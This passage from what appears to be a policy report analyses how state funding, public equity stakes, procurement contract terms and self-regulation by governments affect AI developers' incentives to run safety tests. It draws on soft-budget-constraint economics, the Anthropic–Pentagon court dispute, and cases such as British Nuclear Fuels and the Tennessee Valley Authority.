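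Outsiders have a say only if the founders disagree or leave. If a majority of the founders can't agree on a vote, the founders' votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders' voting share lapses once the company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so the trust looks more like an independent check than the shareholders do. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would act as a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

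The same structure protects the founders from shareholders who want a faster release, which may be its best feature. But safety then depends on what seven people choose, and outsiders have little leverage over them.

Investors have not penalized companies for giving shareholders weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures suggest that investors will give up votes for growth, but they don't prove that weak voting rights improve returns, because founders of the most promising companies can probably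 insist on keeping control.

### The soft budget constraint

When a state funds the program directly, K nearly disappears. The government borrows against its tax revenue, and the buyers of its bonds don't ask whether a particular laboratory ran a particular test. Only the government itself can still threaten to stop paying.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained in 1979 why that threat often fails. Socialist enterprises knew that the state would cover their losses, so they paid little attention to costs. He called this a soft budget constraint, meaning that the funder sets a budget but cannot hold the enterprise to it. Kornai's explanation relied on political motives, such as the wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* that the same thing can happen when the funder cares only about profit.

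Suppose a ministry gives a laboratory $1 billion to build a model. A good project finishes on that money, but a bad one needs a second billion and then yields $1.5 billion. Only the manager knows at the start which kind it is. When a bad project runs out of cash, the first billion is already spent. The ministry loses $1 billion if it stops, but only $500 million overall if it pays the second billion. So it pays, although nobody would have agreed at the start to spend $2 billion to get $1.5 billion.

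The manager can also foresee that the ministry will pay for a bad project rather than cancel it, and so proposes the project. If the ministry were sure to cancel, a manager who gains from finishing and suffers from cancellation would never propose it.

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the money among lenders who can't easily see what the others are doing. Suppose a finished project is worth $3 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Close supervision costs the first lender $0.9 billion and raises the chance of success from 30 to 80 percent. A single rich lender that supervises expects 0.8 × $3 billion − $0.9 billion = $1.5 billion, the figure above, so it pays the second billion.

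Suppose the first lender has only $1 billion and needs a second bank. If the second bank expects close supervision, it will ask for $1.25 billion if the project succeeds, leaving the first lender with $1.75 billion. The first lender would then make 0.8 × 1.75 − 0.9 = $0.5 billion by supervising and 0.3 × 1.75 = $0.525 billion by not supervising, so it does slightly better by neglecting the project. The second bank foresees this and expects only a 30 percent chance of success. It would therefore need more than $3.3 billion from a project worth $3 billion, so it refuses to lend and the project ends. Managers with bad projects learn not to start them.

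A safety condition on public money is a threat of the same kind. A ministry may announce that a laboratory must pass an audit to receive its second billion. But if the laboratory fails the audit after spending the first billion, cancelling costs the ministry half a billion more than continuing. Threatening the manager personally may not help either. Dewatripont and Maskin mention jail as a possible deterrent, but add that it is less effective if the project can't be finished without the manager.

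The same argument applies to private funders. A few very rich investors would face the same temptation as a state, and Anthropic, which has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, is in no immediate danger if a lender withdraws. States are the extreme case because they have the most money and can print more.

A ministry might still cancel one program as a warning to the others. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, concedes that the models assume, without explaining why, that such a reputation for toughness fails. The tactic also requires other programs to warn, and a country with one national champion has none. Maskin also describes a model by the economist Ilya Segal in which a monopoly deliberately skips a cost-saving investment because the government will subsidize it to keep it running. A national champion could likewise put off buying safety equipment until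 the ministry pays for it. When several firms compete, each runs the risk that the government will let it close.

### Adding strategic value

So far the ministry has cared only about money. Let V be the money that a finished project brings in, G its strategic value to the government, and D the damage the government expects if the project continues without a safety measure, all in billions of dollars. The government pays the second billion when

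V + G − D > 1

The table uses invented values to show how much damage the government would have to expect before it stopped. It leaves out the first billion because the government can't get that money back.

| V | G | Pays again if D is zero? | Worth $2 billion at the start? | Stops once D reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | No | No | Already stopped |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | No | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | Yes | No | 0.5 |
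| 1.5 | 0.3 | Yes | No | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |

With V at 0.6, a commercial lender would abandon the project. A strategic value of 0.6 is enough to keep it going, even though the total of 1.2 is well below the full cost of 2. In the bottom row, the government isn't making a mistake by its own standards, since it would have paid $2 billion from the beginning. But its threat to stop over safety is weaker, because each extra billion of strategic value raises the damage it will tolerate before cancelling by a billion.

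Dewatripont and Maskin similarly find that a central funder that counts social benefits along with profit will refinance bad projects even more readily. The benefits in their model go to the project's manager and differ from national power, but they enter the funder's calculation in the same way.

No sales figures measure G, so if an audit goes badly, ministers can conclude that the program matters more than they had thought.

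D can also grow. A government that takes a possible catastrophe seriously may expect far more damage than any bank would, and cancel a profitable program. Under the inequality, the expected damage must outweigh the program's expected benefits, in the judgment of people who may be responsible for both.

### Public stakes in American AI companies

The United States has considered owning shares in companies that otherwise stay private. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in grants in return for equity, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

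In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent levy on AI companies, payable in shares. When asked that month about stakes in AI developers, President Trump spoke of an arrangement in which the public "becomes a partner with the companies." By then, White House officials had been talking to Altman for more than a year about OpenAI donating equity to a fund for American households. The 5 percent figure that Moon reported in July was part of those talks.

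Neither plan seems to have gone much further. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) still discussed both as proposals in late August. None of the five classes of stock in Anthropic's October filing is for the government.

Supporters see a public stake in AI companies mainly as a way to share wealth and win public trust. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a small public stake could make the companies more accountable, but also calls it "political insurance" for them. A company might find giving up 5 percent of its equity cheaper than strict regulation or an antitrust case, and a state that owns part of a company may become less willing to investigate it or impose liability rules. Zuckerman also worries that a stake could protect companies from regulation.

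If a safety order delayed the next model of a developer worth $1 trillion and cut the company's value by 4 percent, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose $2 billion on paper, and one with a 50 percent stake would lose $20 billion. The smaller loss would be tiny relative to the federal budget, so the financial incentive to be lenient with the company is weak at 5 percent and quite strong at 50. With a stake of either size, a president who has told voters that the shares will make them rich could also have a political reason to be lenient.

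Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with few or no votes and no promise of rescue. These rules would help keep politicians from dictating models' outputs. They would also prevent the state from using its shares to stop a dangerous release, so the proposal with these safeguards adds almost no safety leverage. Even voting shares might not add much. Under Anthropic's structure, a government that held half of all Class A stock would have about a quarter of the votes, compared with the founders' 50.1 percent. China's state AI fund is in a similar position at DeepSeek.

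Ownership might still give officials information and a place in internal discussions, which a regulator may lack. Whether this access outweighs the conflict of interest depends largely on whether someone other than the owner enforces the rules.

### When strategic funding favors safety

A funder that doesn't need its money back can accept delays. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by 5 percent, delaying it four weeks for testing would cost about $260 million in revenue. A state laboratory with no customers loses no revenue from such a delay and has no leases to cover from sales.

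Dewatripont and Maskin give this point a firmer basis, since the dispersed lending that stops bad projects also stops good slow ones. For example, a developer might be able to build a system quickly for $1 billion and earn $1.2 billion, or take twice as long, spend $2 billion and earn $3 billion. The slow version makes five times the profit, but small lenders may not supply the second billion, so the developer builds the quick one. Large, patient funders can support the slow version, and in the model they gain more from good long projects than they lose on bad ones. A soft budget is therefore an advantage if the extra time is needed for careful testing.

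Private owners may also reduce quality in ways that a contract doesn't rule out. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyzes this problem, with prisons as its main example. A private prison company keeps whatever it saves by hiring cheaper guards, and if the contract can't specify every aspect of quality, the prisoners bear the consequences. A public manager who made the same cut would keep little or none of the saving. Suppose an AI contractor on a fixed fee can save $2 million by dismissing a team that looks for dangerous behavior, and the public then bears $10 million of expected harm. The contractor has much more reason to dismiss the team than a salaried laboratory director would.

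Hart, Shleifer and Vishny argue that public managers gain little from cutting quality but also little from improving it, so public ownership works best where new ideas about quality are unimportant. New ideas matter in AI safety, because many of the tests and controls it needs don't exist yet. The prison argument therefore supports public ownership more strongly for keeping established safety procedures than for inventing new ones.

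Maskin adds that state control can be more efficient than private ownership when the government's aims beyond profit align with public welfare. Pursuing national prestige or military strength serves public welfare less reliably than, say, running a hospital.

### Rivalry between states

Patience also depends on whether a rival is close to getting there first. A Swiss university group loses very little by testing a translation model for another month. But an American or Chinese program that treats AI as a contest for power may be less willing than any company to accept a month's delay.

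Private developers face the same pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that the industry must slow its improvement of frontier models. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, he also expected the perceived need to stay ahead of China to limit how far democracies could slow down. A company can slow its own work but not its competitors', and the same holds for countries. Replacing private money with public money removes the quarterly revenue target but does not solve this problem, and it makes the problem worse if the funder backed the program to beat a rival.

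States can limit their competition with each other by signing treaties and checking that the other side complies. Companies mostly lack this option because competitors that agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites, even though each had strong strategic reasons to keep the other out.

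## Customers and procurement conditions

The middle term in the compliance inequality, R, is the business a developer expects to lose if it skips a safety measure. It depends on whether customers can detect poor safety, whether they have another supplier, and whether the seller needs their money. In symbols,

R = q × w × P

Here q is the chance that customers learn about the skipped measure, w is the share of their business they would then take elsewhere, and P is the seller's profit from them. The $9 million in the earlier example could come from a 30 percent chance of discovery, a 30 percent loss of business and $100 million in profit.

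### When customers have leverage

Customers notice some failures quickly. A translator who checks a model's output will see within a day that it garbles names. But a utility that buys a grid-control system can't learn from ordinary use how the system would behave in a storm that comes once in twenty years. It has to run its own tests or rely on someone else's. So customers tend to be least likely to detect rare, severe failures, which matter most for safety.

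A second supplier gives a customer leverage only if the customer can practically switch. A hospital that has built its records system around one model may need a year to replace it, so the developer may have less reason to act on the hospital's complaints. Developers also differ in how much they need customers' money. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing leases needs its customers as a group, but it may have so many that it can ignore any one of them.

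Even a customer with a lot of leverage uses it mainly to protect itself. The utility cares about blackouts because they reduce its revenue, and it cares about burned drivers only to the extent that they sue it or complain to its regulator.

### What changes when the state pays

Governments that pay for domestic AI often want their own ministries to use it. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told federal agencies that it is US policy to "buy American" when they buy AI. American agencies lose little leverage this way because several of the leading developers are American. In a country with one national champion, the same instruction would leave agencies without a second supplier.

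Suppose ministries that are required to buy from domestic suppliers bring in half of the developer's $100 million profit. The share of business at risk falls from 30 to 15 percent, and R falls from $9 million to $4.5 million. The developer's expected losses then total $20.5 million, just above the $20 million cost of the test. If the ministries bring in four-fifths of the profit, R falls to $1.8 million and the developer skips the test.

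Public services add another problem, because the person who uses the service isn't the customer. Suppose a ministry buys a model to screen applications for disability benefits. An applicant whom the model wrongly rejects has direct evidence of the fault but can't apply to a different ministry. The ministry could change suppliers, but it may never hear about the error, and a wrongful rejection saves it money. The applicant may not know a model was involved. Privacy International complains in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) that outsiders know little about how the models in public services handle people's data.

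Customers' complaints can sometimes push a supplier to improve, as lost business does in a market. The economist Albert Hirschman compared the two pressures in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), using the example of Nigeria's state railway, which kept performing badly even as it lost freight to trucks. He suggested that competition had made reform less likely, because managers who could count on treasury funding didn't much worry about lost revenue, and the shippers who left were the ones who would have complained loudest. The developer of a state-funded AI model could likewise face less pressure to improve it if banks and hospitals buy foreign models and the remaining users have no choice.

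Some programs have no sales to lose. South Korea's A.X K1 is free, for example, so its developer loses no license fee when a user rejects it. The ministry that funded the model might still count downloads as evidence of success, and a model that nobody trusts would embarrass the ministry, but it can pick a different measure of success.

### Safety terms in contracts

A buyer can also write safety requirements into the contract. A testing term makes the sale depend on test results before delivery. Audit rights let the buyer examine the system and the developer's records after delivery. An incident-notice term obliges the developer to report failures within a set time, ideally including failures at other customers. These three terms raise q. A termination term, which lets the buyer stop paying and leave after certain failures, raises w.

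Vought's memo requires some of these terms. Agencies must test products before buying them, as far as practicable. Contracts must let them evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. Agencies that run their own evaluations should use data the vendor can't see, which makes it harder to build a model that merely passes the test. Contracts must also make it easier to change suppliers, for example by having the vendor help transfer data and models. Vought encourages, but doesn't require, agencies to demand that a vendor restore the old version if a new one falls short. His list of contract terms includes notice of new features but not of incidents.

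A companion memo covers "high-impact" AI, such as a system whose output largely decides who gets a government benefit. According to The National Law Review, agencies must stop or pause any such system that doesn't meet minimum requirements, which include human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. They must also publish any waivers and the reasons for them. Under these rules, a rejected benefits applicant could appeal but still couldn't choose a different supplier.

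One of the toughest termination terms in US government purchasing concerns political bias. An executive order of July 2025 requires contracts for language models to let an agency charge the vendor the cost of removing a model that breaks rules on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, if the vendor fails to fix it in a reasonable time. The government could attach the same penalty to a failed safety test.

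Vought's requirements don't apply to most strategic programs. The memo exempts intelligence agencies, AI for national security systems such as weapons and military command networks, and most AI that agencies buy for research. The last exemption probably covers much of the Genesis Mission. The Pentagon tests models under its own procedures, but the memo doesn't require it to test these systems.

Procurement conditions are difficult to enforce when the buyer and the funder are the same government. The official who would terminate a contract usually works for the agency that wants the system, and would have to explain the delay to superiors. If a state laboratory builds a model for another department, there may be no contract that a court would enforce, and both sides answer to the same head of government. The same problem affects safety terms attached to grants or to free computing time on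 public supercomputers. Auditors and inspectors general can expose a breach but generally can't cancel the purchase. Rival bidders have a motive to challenge the purchase, but they usually complain about losing the sale rather than about safety tests the winner skipped.

### British purchasing rules

The United Kingdom relies more on general purchasing law. Under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, a public body must normally set at least three performance indicators for a contract worth more than £5 million and publish the supplier's results every year. It may exclude a supplier from later contracts for poor performance. But none of the indicators has to concern safety. British guidance on buying AI recommends testing and risk assessment, though it does not bind departments the way Vought's memo binds American agencies.

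The British law is stronger in one respect, because suppliers can sue a public body that breaks it, while outsiders generally can't sue to enforce a White House memo. Both leave out national security purchases, and a British department can exempt a contract from the Act on those grounds.

Some of the British government's arrangements with AI developers may not count as purchases. It has signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and a deal with OpenAI. Privacy International reports that officials call such partnerships "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to scale up the tools instead of using them off the shelf. A department that isn't paying a developer can't withhold payment when the developer skips a test.

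### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

A buyer can also use its leverage to remove restrictions that a supplier wants to keep, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic in 2026. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) details the facts, most of which are undisputed.

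Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had little chance of detecting a breach, and it had no technical means of stopping one.

In the fall of 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to include similar wording in all of its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth said that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

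He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. One of the laws behind the designation addresses the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Congress passed it out of concern about global supply chains for information technology. On March 4, Emil Michael, the official who had written the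 justification, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

The ban threatened much more than Anthropic's Pentagon agreement of up to $200 million. The company told the court, without rebuttal from the government, that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, including at least half of what it earned from defense contractors and similar clients. Most of the government's leverage therefore came from its power over Anthropic's other customers. A developer that depended on state funding would have found it even harder to refuse.

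### The court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin, a federal trial judge in California, suspended one designation within weeks. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court was more willing to let one company lose money than to have judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

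On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The evidence showed that the company couldn't reach or alter a model once the department was running it. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update, but the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining objection was that it distrusted the company.

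Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose a vendor other than Anthropic. It also had less effect on contractors than Hegseth's announcement might suggest, because government lawyers had already conceded in court that the designation wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal.

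The appeals court reached the opposite result on the other designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld it two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. At the May hearing, the same two judges had suggested that unpredictable technology from a vendor the government didn't trust could be enough of a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

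Both rulings can stand because they apply different statutes. Lin's ruling blocks the wider, government-wide campaign against Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit's lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply. But the judges disagreed about whether the government had violated the Constitution.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The September ruling still stood on November 20, when Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to the request because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

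### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is that elected officials should decide which lawful operations the military carries out, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. It also argues that a commander under attack can't wait for a company's permission. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

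Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that the company's model, Claude, was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

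Anthropic's claim to set the limit seems stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Whether a model can choose targets reliably is partly an engineering question, and a manufacturer is entitled to say what its product can do, though the department can run its own tests. Legislators should decide how far a government may watch its citizens. But an "all lawful uses" term offers no protection against surveillance that the law doesn't yet address, and until it does, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit.

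That limit lasts only while the buyer has no alternative. There seems to be no public record of Anthropic's restrictions stopping a particular military use, and by May 2026 the department had agreements with eight other companies. A state can also avoid suppliers' terms by running a model whose weights it already holds. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) recommends open-weight models to governments because a vendor can't take them away. A license may still prohibit certain uses, but the developer would have to discover the breach and then enforce the license against a government.

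### British Nuclear Fuels

A foreign customer, Kansai Electric Power, had more success with British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a company owned by the British government. Kansai, which ran the Takahama nuclear plant in Japan, was a customer for MOX, a reactor fuel that BNFL made from plutonium and uranium oxides at Sellafield, in northwest England. BNFL's workers were supposed to double-check the diameter of the fuel pellets by measuring a sample by hand, but some copied figures from earlier batches instead.

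On August 20, 1999, BNFL discovered false data in records for fuel it was still making for Takahama. It told Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate on September 10 and notified Kansai's contractor the next day, according to The Japan Times' *Chronology of MOX falsification* (2000). BNFL insisted that the records for another batch, already shipped to Japan, were genuine. That December it admitted that some of those records were also false, and Kansai withdrew its application to use the fuel, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Kansai cancels MOX burning* reported.

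British officials traveled to Japan to apologize, but Kansai insisted that the fuel go back to Sellafield, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In July 2000 BNFL agreed to take it back and pay about £40 million in compensation. Armed ships left Takahama with the fuel in July 2002 and reached England that September, almost three years after it had arrived in Japan.

In February 2000 the British inspectorate blamed a "systematic management failure" in a published report, according to Nuclear Engineering International. BNFL separately had to satisfy the inspectorate before it could restart the plant. The inspectors concluded that the fuel was safe to use, because machines had already measured every pellet, but Kansai still refused it. The company and Japan's industry minister said they had lost all confidence in BNFL, according to WSWS (2000), a socialist news site. The customer,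 not the regulator, therefore brought about the return of the fuel and the compensation.

The management changes are harder to attribute. BNFL's chief executive, John Taylor, resigned within two weeks of the inspectors' report, but by then Kansai had been refusing the fuel for about two months.

The government also postponed its plan to sell part of the company. edie's *Sellafield reprocessing plant could re-open* attributes the postponement to the inspectors' criticism. edie's *High level resignations expected following damning report on Sellafield's safety infractions* reports that the company lost Kansai's contract and that the sale had depended on Japanese MOX business. The criticism and the lost contract probably both contributed to the postponement.

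Kansai had leverage because it could run its reactors on ordinary uranium fuel and because BNFL needed Japanese orders. BNFL had built a full-scale MOX plant that was still awaiting government approval, according to the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. Kansai was weakest at detection because it couldn't easily remeasure pellets sealed inside metal rods, so it depended on BNFL's own admissions and on the regulators. When the Japanese embassy asked about the false data, the British ministry passed the questions to the inspectorate to answer directly, according to Hansard (1999), the record of Parliament.

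The British government approved the opening of the new plant in October 2001 despite the loss of Kansai's business. It left about £470 million of construction costs out of the economic case because the money was already spent. The plant was designed to make 120 tonnes of fuel a year but made less than 15 tonnes in a decade. Its owners announced its closure in 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident made further Japanese orders unlikely.

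## Regulators overseeing their own government's programs

The inspectorate that criticized British Nuclear Fuels belonged to the same government that owned the company. Such a regulator can issue the same orders it would give a private firm, but it has weaker threats to back them up. A regulator's fine is part of L, the expected legal penalties in the compliance inequality, and public ownership can reduce that fine even where no immunity applies.

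### Why threats weaken against a public body

In *Can the Government Regulate Itself?* (1977), James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal considered what happens when a policy requires one government agency to change the behavior of another. They thought this problem might matter more than the red tape and inefficiency people usually complain about. They concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." If so, people who want strict rules may have to leave the work to private organizations.

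If a regulator fines a ministry's AI laboratory $10 million for skipping a safety test, the money returns to the treasury that funds the laboratory, so the government as a whole loses nothing. Unless the ministry makes up the difference, the laboratory has $10 million less for research, and the public, whom the test would have protected, gets less for its taxes.

A threat to close the laboratory is even less believable. Konisky and Teodoro point out in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015) that a regulator can shut down a private firm because another firm will take over its customers. A public monopoly has no replacement, and the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the Navy for polluting.

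Obeying the rules can also cost a public body more than a private company, so C rises while L falls. A private power company can usually recover the price of a new filter from its customers, but an agency's managers have to ask politicians for a larger budget or permission to raise rates.

The regulator has its own costs to weigh. Konisky and Teodoro assume that it punishes a violation when tolerating it would cost more than punishing it, and that punishing it carries the risk of losing an appeal. Let T be the cost of tolerating the violation, A the cost of imposing a penalty, and r the chance that the violator gets the penalty overturned. The regulator then acts when

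T(1 − r) > A

If T is 10 and A is 4, a company with a 20 percent chance of winning its appeal will face a penalty, because the left side is 8. An agency with a 70 percent chance won't, because the left side is 3, and it may never have to file the appeal.

Agencies are more likely to win partly because they can turn to legislators as well as judges. Davies and Probst (2001) report in *Regulating Government* that after an Army base in Alaska received an environmental penalty, Ted Stevens, a senator from the state, added a clause to the 1999 defense spending bill. It barred the Defense Department from paying any such penalty without specific approval from Congress. President Clinton said the clause troubled him, but the military needed its budget and the clause became law.

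Regulators may also sympathize with other public servants, which would raise A. Some federal officials whom Davies and Probst interviewed said "we" when talking about a different agency. Davies and Probst suspect this attitude matters but doubt anyone will ever be able to measure its effect.

### Public and private bodies under the same rules

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory by comparing government-owned and privately owned American facilities that do the same job. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 89 percent of the utilities.

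They then estimated how much ownership mattered after controlling for factors such as a facility's size, past violations and state, and the surrounding county's income and poverty.

| Outcome | Public bodies compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean air violation in a year | 1 percentage point more likely (about 9% above the average rate) | Yes |
| High-priority clean air violation | 1 point more likely (about 20% above) | Yes |
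| Drinking water health violations | 0.02 more a year (14% above) | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 0.18 more a year (29% above) | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean air violation | Almost no difference | No |
| Fine after a clean air violation | 5 points less likely (about 20% less) | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3 points less likely | No |

All the differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but several are small. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke the clean air rules in a given year, so one extra percentage point means roughly 12 violators in 100 instead of 11. Most public facilities obeyed the rules in most years. The difference in sanctions is close to zero, and the evidence that regulators went easier on governments is good only for fines.

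The gap is widest for monitoring violations, in which a utility fails to take enough water samples or report results on time. Konisky and Teodoro consider this the better measure of management, because a health violation can result from a dirty river. A missed sample is also the closest thing in the study to a skipped safety test on an AI model.

The study provides less evidence about strategic programs than its size suggests. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants, and the federal government owned only 15. A town's waterworks has no strategic value and little political support in the capital, so regulators might treat a national program much more gently. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean air sample to facilities of every kind, public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

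Ownership also isn't random, since governments often run hospitals in places that private owners avoid, and county averages can't fully correct for that. The data cover only recorded violations, so if inspectors overlook problems at public facilities, the true gap is wider. Public utilities might miss more samples because they don't fear fines or because their councils won't pay for more staff. Comparing owners can't separate these causes, and a larger fine would help only with the first.

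Davies and Probst had earlier found that public water systems seemed to comply better than private ones, the reverse of Konisky and Teodoro's result, but warned that their data were poor. The two studies may also have compared different kinds of systems, since many private water systems are tiny and Konisky and Teodoro left out systems serving fewer than 10,000 people. Under the Clean Water Act, which covers discharges into rivers, Davies and Probst found that public bodies complied less well than private ones.

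### China's central state firms

National champions resemble strategic AI programs more than town waterworks do. In *Central Protectionism in China*, Eaton and Kostka (2017) collected 2,370 reported environmental violations between 2004 and 2016 by companies that China's central government owns. Six companies accounted for 62 percent of them: the power generators Guodian, Huadian, Huaneng and Datang, and the oil companies Sinopec and CNPC.

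That figure is not adjusted for company size. A company with hundreds of power stations will break more rules than one with ten, even if each station is equally careful, so a fair comparison would need violations per plant or per unit of output. It would also need data on private firms, which the database doesn't include. Eaton and Kostka acknowledge that they can't say whether central state firms behave worse than others, and they cite earlier research in which small private polluters were the usual offenders. Their count is probably also too low, because local officials had reasons to keep some violations out of the records.

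Their interviews and case histories are better evidence, because they describe how enforcement failed. One problem was the firms' rank. In 2010, 54 of the roughly 120 central firms had a head with the full rank of minister, while the environmental agency had become a ministry only in 2008. In Shanxi province, district officials who wanted two state-owned power companies to save energy appealed without success to the city, the province, and finally the parent company's headquarters in Beijing. The officials worried that if they pushed harder, the companies would cut the district's electricity. In another province, Anshan Iron and Steel refused to replace outdated equipment and then ignored an order to stop production.

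The managers had little personal reason to comply. The agency that holds the state's shares helped evaluate them each year, largely on profit and growth, and the environment ministry had no say. These firms were under strong pressure to make money, so they aren't examples of funding without commercial return. Their case suggests that a state that wants its champions to grow may protect them from its own rules whether or not it expects a profit.

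Some penalties got a response. In Shaanxi province, a PetroChina subsidiary refused to pay about 960 million yuan in pollution fees and compensation, and even the vice-governor couldn't persuade it. It returned to negotiations after officials got a court to freeze 22 of its bank accounts in October 2013. That August, the environment ministry had announced that it would stop approving new projects by PetroChina and Sinopec because they had missed pollution targets. Both measures withheld something the companies needed immediately. By contrast, the city of Anqing made Sinopec pay a fine of 90,000 yuan, which was trivial for the company, and even that required a former vice-mayor as head of the local environmental bureau and support from Beijing.

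### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company that the US government has owned since 1933, resisted environmental regulators for decades and eventually spent billions of dollars complying with their demands. Robert Durant's thesis *EPA, TVA, and pollution control* compares the TVA's responses to two sets of rules in the 1970s. The TVA complied fairly quickly with limits on the heat its plants released into rivers but held out for years against limits on sulfur dioxide from burning coal.

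Health groups and states sued over the sulfur dioxide, and the TVA agreed to clean up ten plants. Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated in *TVA's Clean Air Settlement With EPA* (1980) that this would cost about $6.1 billion over the plants' lifetimes, more than half of it for better coal. The agreement was still in litigation, but the TVA had already committed 58 percent of the capital cost because it believed it would face penalties if it stopped. This meets the test of a recorded expense caused by a lever, though the lawsuits may not have been the only cause, since President Carter had also appointed a new chairman, David Freeman, who favored settling.

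The TVA escaped a different environmental law after losing in court. The Cato Institute's *Snail Darters* recounts how the Supreme Court ruled in June 1978 that the Endangered Species Act required the TVA to give up the nearly finished $100 million Tellico Dam to save a three-inch fish. Congress exempted the dam the following year, and the TVA completed it.

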